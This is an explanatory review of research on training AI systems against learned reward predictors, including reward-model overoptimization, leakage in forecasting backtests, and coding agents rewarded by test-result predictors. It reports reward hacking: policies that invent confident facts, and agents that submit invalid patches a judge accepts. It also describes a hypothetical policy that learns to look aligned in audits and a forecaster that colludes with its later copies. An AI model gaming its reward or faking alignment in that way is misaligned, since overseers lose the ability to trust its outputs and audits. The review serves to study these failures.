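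To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and fitted predictors to M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each predictor they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest predictor, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

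Growth stayed slow when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, which is relevant to outcomes as noisy as renewals. But Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to pick the best n, which a company waiting for outcomes can't do. They also trained no policies, and only used best-of-n selection and reweighted sampled responses to approximate the KL-penalized optimum.

### Equal accuracy, opposite failures

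Wang and colleagues used the average of two gold reward models as the true reward. They built one predictor from a Qwen language model and another from a Llama model, matched so that both agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out comparisons. They then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each predictor with a KL penalty, running each combination three times.

By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in predicted score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score leveled off and fell at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute this to the penalty, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. Much of a policy's gain in predicted score can therefore be spurious even when its gold score barely falls.

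The two predictors had equal backtest accuracy, but the policies trained against them behaved very differently, which the averages do not show. Neither predictor could check facts. The Qwen predictor scored confident detail highly, while the Llama predictor favored answers that explained how to look something up. When asked about laws, towns and studies that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen predictor invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 17% to 30% for policies trained against the Llama predictor. However, the policies trained against the Llama predictor left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

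Improving the predictors' accuracy with more data made them overestimate gains less. Under best-of-64 selection, the share of the predicted gain that was absent from the gold models' scores fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A simulator can record the true outcome of an attempt without relying on another model's judgment. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against visual reward models, which score images of the robot at work against a written instruction. In one task, the robot was told to open the middle drawer. A reward model called Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. The simulator recorded which drawers had moved, so the researchers could separate what they call wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer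 instead, from other failures.

They trained five policies against Robometer and, as a control, five directly on the simulator's record of task completion.

| | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the simulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |

The Robometer policies succeeded more often, but their wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 percentage points, slightly more than their successes did. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed this. The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per reward, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the control policies and 8.3% for the untrained policy.

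Robometer had also passed a conventional accuracy test. AUROC, the usual statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

The overall AUROC of 0.850 is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each one is. Wrong-object failures were 17% of all failures, and Robometer's AUROC on them was 0.539. Its AUROC on the other failures must therefore have been about 0.91 (0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850). Those other failures were mostly attempts that made little progress and were easy to recognize.

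### Predicting which failures will grow

The researchers could have used the same scores to anticipate the problem before training. At the optimum under a strong KL penalty, a kind of attempt becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so successes and wrong-object failures should both become more common, and the remaining attempts less common.

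A rough calculation gives changes of about the same size as those measured. The averages imply a mean score of 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score for its kind and the KL penalty's β were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. In the experiment, success rose to 27% and wrong-object failures to 25%.

Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training on another task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks replaced correct ones, and they compared the scores of those two outcomes. In one layout, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase there but not in two other layouts. Training raised the rate of decoy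 stacks from 20% to 69% in the first layout and eliminated them in the others.

Across nine studies on the two tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The researchers also used the rule to design a repair. They put the objects that the instruction did not name back in their original positions and rendered the frames again before scoring them, so moving the wrong object earned no reward. In the drawer task, training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. Developers can use this repair only where they can reset the scene, and the sales company cannot reset a customer's conversation.

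The prediction step is easier to transfer. The overpromising pitch scores far above the average conversation, so the rule predicts its growth without new renewal data, as long as someone has thought to treat the pitch as a category.

Predictions of this kind also become less reliable as training continues. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how reward models scored features such as headers and lists, and settled their forecasts before starting 54 training runs. They excluded two of the eight edits because response length ran out of control. For the other six, they correctly forecast whether a feature would become more or less common in all 20 cases where the forecast direction was the same for every starting policy. They also ranked the edits by how much each would widen the gap between predicted and gold scores.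 This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual order over the first 30 training steps, but the order had reversed by step 200. The order did hold for three ordinary upgrades of the reward model.

### A hand-written reward for legal answers

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows a much larger collapse, but with a handwritten reward formula instead of a learned one. The formula gave answers credit for citations, legal terms and length, but not for being correct. Sahoo and Shenk used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model against it on yes-or-no legal questions. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 separate questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

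The researchers marked most of those answers incorrect because they lacked a final "yes" or "no" in the required form. The share of responses that had one fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The answer had to go on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The formula rewarded length even beyond that limit, and responses grew until they reached it. The model may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or the limit may have cut its answers off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell which without a longer limit, and they ran the training only once.

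The experiment shows how completely training can satisfy a reward that ignores the outcome. It is weak evidence about backtests because the researchers fitted no predictor. A backtest would also probably have rejected the formula, since a similar score built from the same three features already had a slightly negative relation to correctness before training.

### What a stand-in scorer leaves out

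A gold reward model also makes errors. If training produces responses that both the predictor and the gold model score too high, the two scores rise together and the experiment does not detect the failure. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Their setup also leaves out any difference between a gold score and what people want.

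In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report that their gold judge of short stories agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, all written by people. They caution that this doesn't establish that the judge agrees with people on stories written by an optimized policy. In effect, they had only backtested the gold judge. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

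Outside judges can reduce the concern. Wang, Du and colleagues used judges from an unrelated family of models, and these agreed with the gold score on about 86% of comparisons. The robot experiments address the concern more directly, because the true outcome was a drawer's position, in simulation and on a real robot. Training can therefore amplify a predictor's mistakes even when no gold model is involved.

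The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to delayed outcomes. Renewals depend partly on budgets and managers that no transcript mentions, so a renewal predictor learns from noisier labels than a predictor of gold scores, which depend only on the text. A gold model also scores the thousandth false promise the same as the first, but customers may learn to distrust such promises. These differences could make the loss larger than in the experiments, while the ceiling on renewal forecasts could make it smaller.

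The sales company would therefore need to measure its own curve. It could stop training at five different KL divergences and give each version of the agent 1,000 customers at the same time. After 90 days, it would know each version's renewal rate to within about three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 50% to 26%, but not to locate a peak only a point or two above the rates on either side.

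## Language-model forecasters tested on questions already resolved

The sales company could give a general-purpose language model the transcript and ask how likely the customer is to renew, instead of fitting its own predictor. Researchers have mostly tested such forecasters on public events, like elections and economic statistics. Those tests show what a backtest measures before anyone trains an agent against the forecasts.

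The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. On average,

- a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p gets an average Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Lower scores are better, so the honest forecast p = q does best, and a scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper*. The first term depends only on the question, which is why Paleka and colleagues warn against comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions. On events with a 5% chance, a forecaster who knows only that rate scores 0.0475 on average.

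### How the answer gets into the test

A model may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. Developers publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date when a model's training data supposedly end. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, this was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked that model when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, its answer identified no meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. The model may have guessed the day rather than recalled it, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

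Many forecasters search the web, and the results can also contain the answer, even when a backtest limits them to pages dated before the forecast. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo with a filter for January to September 2024, and found a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can leak later information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

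The choice of questions can reveal the answer even to a model with no information from after the question was asked. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher includes the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have an answer by 2025 only if the answer is no. The sales company would make the same mistake if it added last month's conversations to its archive as soon as their outcomes were known. Renewals take 90 days to confirm, so the only recent conversations in the archive would be those that ended in cancellation.

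Questions that researchers generate from old news articles have a related fault. Because newspapers report what happened, a question can give away its own answer. One such question is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on a set of such questions, without giving it any news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time.

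### How much leakage improves the score

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the outcome. For 71% of questions, at least one page contained a strong hint about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page contained the outcome itself.

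They then took 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page stated the answer, and had a model forecast them from different sets of pages. The model scored 0.242 with only the leak-free pages, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 with the pages that gave strong hints or the answer. This difference shows how much leaks can matter, but it doesn't measure how much they distort a typical backtest, because the researchers chose only questions whose answers had leaked.

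Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not fully stop it from using that knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on questions resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have exposed the leak.

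The remaining 52% isn't necessarily recall of outcomes, because a model also has more background knowledge about the months just before its cutoff. Li and colleagues tried to rule out differences in question difficulty by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. The model with the later cutoff scored 0.136 and the other 0.204. But the first model had trained on more recent news, which could have helped even where it didn't contain the answers.

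Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this second effect is large enough to produce false positives in a common check for leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061, and the check would have flagged all four.

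They define *inflation* as the difference between the error a model would make using only legitimate information and the error it actually makes on questions from before its cutoff. They prove that inflation cannot be determined from forecasts and outcomes alone. If the measured Brier score is 0.15, the score using only legitimate information could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and testing on more questions does not narrow the range.

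They also propose a simple model of partial recall, in which leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − w times the honest error, so

inflation = honest Brier score × w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.36. If the model half remembers the outcome and forecasts 0.7, the error falls to 0.09, which gives it 75% of the improvement it would get from full recall. Leakage therefore matters most on surprising outcomes, where the error without leakage is large. These are also the cases where a backtest without leakage would reveal the most about a predictor's mistakes.

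To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of certain forecasting questions. Inflation was about 0.01 when one document stated a question's outcome and 0.063 when 64 did. There was no inflation on questions whose outcomes were not stated in any document.

### Correcting or preventing it

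Correcting a backtest for leakage requires outside information, and Zhang and Stadie offer two sources. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, while recall of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that date indicates leakage. An auditor can also take the tested model's change in scores and subtract the change over the same period for a similar model that has not seen the outcomes. The difference estimates the average inflation, which the auditor adds back to the measured error.

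The first method found a jump of 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The second found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious in the simple before-and-after check, although it could have missed inflation smaller than 0.05 to 0.10. The jump is also an imprecise measure of inflation. In the experiment with two copies, it was 0.052 when the average inflation was 0.024, partly because most of the planted outcomes were "no" and the model then leaned toward "no" on later questions.

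To prevent leaks, *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions whose forecast date falls after a model's cutoff, restricts the model's searches by date, and has a second model filter the results. An audit found leaks in 1.37% of the remaining results. Each attempt can involve 20 results, so if leaks were independent, about a quarter of such attempts would include at least one, though it might not reveal the answer. *WorldReasoner* (2026) is stricter about the cutoff and drops questions that opened before it, because the training data may contain part of the evidence.

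Zhang and colleagues check the forecaster's reasoning instead. Their method splits the reasoning into claims, finds when each became public, and estimates how much each moved the forecast. Their forecasting system then discards claims that are too recent and forecasts from the rest. Across three models, this cut the leaked share of influential reasoning by 83% to 89% compared with date-filtered search alone. They also tried the system on three tasks, each scored differently on a scale from 0 to 1.

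| Task | Score with date-filtered search | Leaked share | Score after checking claims | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking stocks through early 2020 | 0.724 | 73.3% | 0.613 | 12.2% |
| Basketball salaries | 0.889 | 61.7% | 0.695 | 12.8% |
| Supreme Court rulings | 0.835 | 32.5% | 0.818 | 5.9% |

A random ranking of stocks would score 0.5, so about half of the apparent skill disappeared. The check barely reduced accuracy on court rulings, which depend largely on older precedents. Some of the accuracy may have been lost because the system mistakenly discarded legitimate claims.

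### Training a forecaster on resolved events

Researchers also use resolved questions for training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions. For each question, the model read news published before a certain date and produced four forecasts, each with its own reasoning. A separate model read later news to establish what had happened. The reward was the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, which gives a forecast of probability p a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Training favored the reasoning behind forecasts that scored above the average of the four.

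All the test questions were later than the training questions. On 293 questions from Metaculus, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The trained model also beat a related model seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

The starting model was hardly better than always forecasting 50%, so part of the gain may come from correcting its overconfidence. *Future-as-Label* compares the trained model with larger models and with the median of several forecasts, but not with a simple recalibration of the starting model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that last comparison.

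*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates improvement in finding evidence from improvement in using it. Its model searches for its own evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates. Training reduced the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions with several possible answers, where equal probabilities would score 0.771. The researchers exchanged evidence between the trained and untrained models and found that training had improved both the search and the use of the evidence.

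Ye and colleagues also show that dividing the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, a routine step in reinforcement learning, can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.3. Their Brier scores then vary about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the division gives less weight to the occasions when it happens. By their formula, training pulls the forecast toward 0.155 instead of 0.3. Subtracting the average reward without dividing avoids this.

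Even without that distortion, the choice of scoring rule affects which errors remain after training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model separately on each of five strictly proper rules, using 7,076 questions. The Brier score improved from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Training on the Brier and logarithmic rules gave almost the same Brier score, but the logarithmic version was better calibrated, while the Brier version ranked events by likelihood more accurately. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance.

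Training on past events can also cause leakage. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that first learns who won an election and then has to forecast the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model then practices forecasting only a short way beyond what it has just learned. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the leak by training on questions that are still open and giving the reward when they resolve, but this means waiting for the outcomes again.

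### When the forecast becomes the reward

Suppose the company removes every leak and its forecaster has a Brier score of 0.18 on last year's customers. That score is correct, but it applies to conversations in which nobody was trying to raise the forecast. The same is true of the public questions. One was whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff in February 2026, and the journalists covering the race were not writing to raise a language model's estimate of his chances. A sales agent trained on the forecast, however, writes half of the evidence the forecaster reads.

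A proper scoring rule does not prevent this. It rewards the forecaster for giving honest probabilities, but it does not apply to the agent, which still does best by getting high ones. Overrating the rare overpromising pitch worsens the forecaster's Brier score on the logs by only 0.005, so the score provides little incentive to correct the mistake. Once the pitch makes up 80% of conversations, the same mistake worsens the score by 0.39.

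The training studies above do not test this situation, since none of them uses the forecasts to reward another agent. Retraining the forecaster on the new agent's conversations would again mean waiting 90 days for each set of outcomes.

### A chain of shorter forecasts

In *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Arun describes a proposal that aims to shorten that wait. He starts with a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon. Asked for a three-month forecast, such a model may produce whatever looks convincing now. Arun argues from the model's incentives and reports no experiment.

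The remedy is to split the forecast into steps. For an election on 7 November:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts what it will say on 7 October. Developers use this answer to reward the August one.
3. On 7 October, it predicts the winner. This answer determines the September reward.
4. On 7 November, the result determines the October reward.

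The model is rewarded for each forecast within a month. The October forecast is scored against the real result, the September forecast against the October one, and the August forecast against the September one, so the best strategy at each step should be to forecast the election honestly. The method resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique that trains each estimate toward a later one. A consistent bias can accumulate. If the model adds two percentage points of optimism at each of the three steps, the August forecast is six points too high. Arun expects training to reduce such biases, because each one produces a measurable error at the next step.

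For the sales company, a forecast on day 30 could take account of complaints about a missing feature and correct an earlier, overoptimistic forecast two months before the renewal date. It would help less with a customer who still believes the feature is coming. The method also assumes that the forecasts do not change the outcome.

Arun warns that the method is "pretty fragile to optimization pressure". For example, a policy trained on forecasts of whether an AI will appear misaligned in an audit could learn to appear aligned in the audit without becoming any safer. Similarly, a sales agent could sign customers up for automatic renewals that they don't notice. Because the billing records would show renewals, even a perfectly accurate forecaster would give those conversations high scores. Arun adds that the forecaster might coordinate with its later copies to make rewards easier to earn, but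 is unsure how serious this would be.

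## Coding agents trained against a model that predicts test results

In programming, researchers have used a predictor's outputs as rewards for training another agent, which was not done with any of the forecasters in the previous section. A coding agent receives a bug report, reads and edits files over many turns, and submits a *patch*, which is a set of changes to the code. Unit tests, small programs that check how the code behaves, then supply the ground truth within hours, whereas the sales company has to wait 90 days. Researchers can therefore backtest a predictor of test results, train an agent against it, and measure the agent's true value without a long delay.

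Tests run quickly but take a lot of work to set up, because each software project needs its own working installation. They also return only pass or fail, and some check behavior unrelated to the bug. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a language model to predict the test result. Given the record of the agent's whole run, including the patch, the model outputs YES or NO for whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO give a score of 0.75. The final version was trained on about 100,000 runs labelled with test results.

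### Two predictors that select equally well

The usual backtest for such a predictor is best-of-k selection (also called best-of-n). The predictor picks one of k attempts at each problem, and the tests are used to measure how often its pick is correct. Shum and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, with 32 attempts at each.

Two of their early predictors, A and B, did almost equally well at selection, raising the share of resolved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points respectively. But when the researchers used them as rewards, the agent trained on A improved smoothly, while training on B became unstable and collapsed.

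An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent attempts one issue six times.

| Attempt | Tests | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Pass | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Fail | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 6 | Fail | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Both predictors score attempt 1 highest, so they do equally well when used to select an attempt. Reinforcement learning also uses the other five scores, because it makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Predictor A's average score is 0.53, and only the three passing attempts score above it. Predictor B's average is 0.60, so training on B makes attempt 4, which failed, more likely and attempt 3, which passed, less likely.

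*AUC*, called AUROC in the robot experiments, shows this difference. It is the share of all pass-fail pairs in which the passing attempt has the higher score. Three passes and three failures make nine pairs. A orders all nine correctly, for an AUC of 1, and B orders six correctly, for an AUC of 0.67.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how well the scores serve as probabilities. Shum and colleagues sorted the scores into ten bins and compared each bin's average score with the share of its runs that passed. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each bin. Suppose 60 of 100 runs score about 0.9 and 60% of them pass, while the other 40 score about 0.2 and 20% of them pass. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

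The real predictors A and B differed by 0.095 in AUC, and B's calibration error was three times A's. B often gave low scores to runs that passed and high scores to runs that failed. Shum and colleagues conclude that a backtest for reinforcement learning should report selection, AUC and calibration together.

### What each measure can miss

A predictor can have good AUC and calibration and still be useless as a reward. Suppose an agent resolves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and the test set has equal numbers of attempts at each. A predictor based only on issue difficulty gives every attempt at an easy issue 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one 0.1. Its ECE is zero, and its AUC over all runs is 0.90. But all attempts at the same issue get the same score, so training on these scores can't teach the agent which attempts were better.

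Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all 16,000 runs together, so this kind of knowledge raises the score. Best-of-k selection would expose the problem because it compares attempts at the same issue. The sales company cannot run that check on its archive because each customer had only one conversation.

A reward can also work well when its calibration is poor. In the training method that Shum and colleagues used, the size of an update depends on how many standard deviations an attempt's score lies above or below the group's average. Halving every score doesn't change these distances, so an agent trained on the halved scores alone would learn exactly as before, although the ECE could be very high. In their data, calibration was only loosely connected to the other measures. Changing the fitting data from two passing runs per failure to one passing run per eight failures raised the ECE on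 one agent's runs from 0.121 to 0.541, but AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738, and the share of issues resolved by best-of-32 selection fell only from 71.0% to 70.6%.

Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that a perfectly calibrated predictor gives the same average update as the true result, but calibration alone does not guarantee this. If half of all runs pass, a predictor that scores every run 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet the agent learns nothing from its scores.

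It is therefore hard to say which of B's faults caused the collapse. The two predictors also learned from different data. A's training data mixed several agents and several collections of issues, with two passing runs for every failing one. B's came from one collection and excluded runs by the agents under test, with four failing runs for every passing one. The researchers turned to AUC and calibration only after they had seen the collapse, so this comparison is the source of their explanation, not a test of it.

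### Training with and without the tests

In their main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained a language model with 30 billion parameters and compared several rewards. The best combined the tests with the final predictor:

- if the patch passed the tests, reward = 1 + score
- if it failed, reward = score
- if the agent never finished, reward = score − 0.5

The agent trained on this reward resolved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on the tests alone, a difference of 15 issues. The predictor could do little damage here because its scores lie between 0 and 1, so a failing run could never get a higher reward than a passing one. It only affected the ranking among passing runs and the ranking among failing runs. The predictor was supplementing known outcomes, which a company waiting for renewals doesn't have.

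Training on the predictor alone is closer to the sales company's position. Progress was faster at first than with tests alone, but weaker later. The researchers also trained an agent on a third, poorly calibrated predictor, which had learned from only 5,000 runs. Its selection performance was comparable, but its AUC was lower. They then evaluated all the agents on four other benchmarks. The figures for these are percentages of tasks solved.

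| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and predictor | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Predictor alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated predictor | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training against the good predictor worked about as well as training on the tests. The poorly calibrated predictor produced an agent that solved between half and two thirds as many tasks as the agent trained on tests. The comparison leaves out the starting policy, so it's unclear how much of this difference is ability the agent lost and how much is ability it never gained. This is a second case in which predictors with similar selection results differed greatly when used for training, and AUC and calibration ranked them correctly.

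The training used no KL penalty, so the good result did not depend on keeping the agent close to its starting policy. This is evidence against the view that any learned reward soon fails without that penalty.

### How the fitting data affected the backtest

As the number of candidates k grew, predictors fitted on more than 20,000 runs generally picked better, while some fitted on fewer than 5,000 picked worse. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliar runs, since a larger pool is more likely to contain one and a single failed run with a very high score is enough to spoil the choice.

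This is overoptimization appearing inside a backtest. Anyone with several logged attempts per task can easily check for it by plotting true success against k and looking for a decline. But the check covers only mild optimization. Choosing among 32 candidates moves the distribution by at most 2.5 nats, according to the formula for best-of-n selection, and reinforcement learning without a penalty can move it much further.

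The researchers also varied which models' runs the predictor learned from. They tested it on runs by two coding agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. The training runs came from the same agent as the test runs (on-policy), from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy), or from a mix of the two.

| Agent and measure | On-policy data | Off-policy data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, AUC | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.804 |
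| Max, AUC | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| Flash, ECE | 0.148 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Max, ECE | 0.067 | 0.145 | 0.082 |
| Flash, best of 32 | 58.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| Max, best of 32 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 70.2% |

Mixed data gave the highest AUC for both agents, while on-policy data alone was hardly better than off-policy data. Neither agent had trained against the predictor, so neither had learned to exploit its mistakes. The table therefore covers only ordinary differences between agents. It doesn't show how much it would help to refit the predictor on runs from an agent that had learned to exploit it.

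### Static scores and training results elsewhere

Two other coding studies support the idea that predictors that score better in advance train better agents. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that searches the project's files for evidence before judging a patch. On runs from SWE-bench Verified, its AUC was 0.810, compared with 0.667 for an earlier predictor. They then trained the same agent, which initially resolved 60.6% of issues, against each predictor. The new predictor raised this to 62.0%, the old one left it at 60.6%, and real tests raised it to 62.4%. The order was the same on two other benchmarks. However, the 1.4-point difference between the predictors is only seven of 500 issues, and the new predictor could also see a correct reference patch, which has no equivalent in a sales conversation.

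*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as a virtual test runner. The model's accuracy rose from 0.578 to 0.712 with the same amount of fitting data when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. Training the agent with this reasoning version was stable, and the agent's success rate rose from 52.0% to 55.0%. With the version that gave verdicts directly, the agent's runs suddenly became much shorter after step 20, as it learned to submit brief, invalid patches that the model marked correct. Most developers would have distrusted the direct version before training because its accuracy was only 0.578.

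Outside coding, the most common static score is agreement with labelled preferences, which has a weaker record. *R-Align* describes a pair of reward models much like A and B. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B both compared answers and explained their choices, and their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained on Qwen3-14B's judgments kept improving, while one trained on RRM-32B's collapsed. The researchers had a third model compare the explanations with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an unsound reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

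Their stricter score counts a choice as correct only if both the answer and the reason are right. On that benchmark, the stricter score had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained policies' average performance, compared with 0.366 for plain accuracy. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures for the other six reward models give correlations on the same benchmark of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score, though two of those six were trained directly on the stricter criterion. Accuracy ranked these six fairly well but did not identify RRM-32B as a failure, and failing models are the ones a developer most needs to find.

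A judge that scores higher on a fixed test set can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges of short stories that reasoned before answering with judges that answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained on the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. The gold judge also answered directly, so it may have shared some preferences with the direct judges.

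### Errors that do no harm

Separating errors by their effect on training makes these mixed results easier to understand. Suppose two checkers each return only 0 or 1. The first gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of patches. The second accepts every correct patch but also accepts the 40% of incorrect patches that use a certain trick. Both have an AUC of 0.80.

Under the first checker, correct patches earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.2, so the agent still learns to write correct patches, though the signal is 60% as strong as a perfect checker's. Under the second, a patch that uses the trick earns as much as a correct one. If the trick is easier to learn than programming, training will make the agent use it more often.

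Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one study they describe, a model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Random errors can also do harm, and a different model in the first study collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. For code generation, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found average losses within one percentage point when random noise affected up to 20% of groups of attempts, although their confidence intervals allow larger losses.

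*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which errors matter under policy gradient, the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning of language models. In the simplest case it considers, training pushes an output up at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's current average.

An error in an output's score usually does no harm if the score is below average. If the average is 0.5, training will still make a bad patch rarer when it gets 0.3 instead of the correct 0. The exception is an excellent output with a wrongly low score, like the sales company's blunt, honest pitch, which training fails to make more common.

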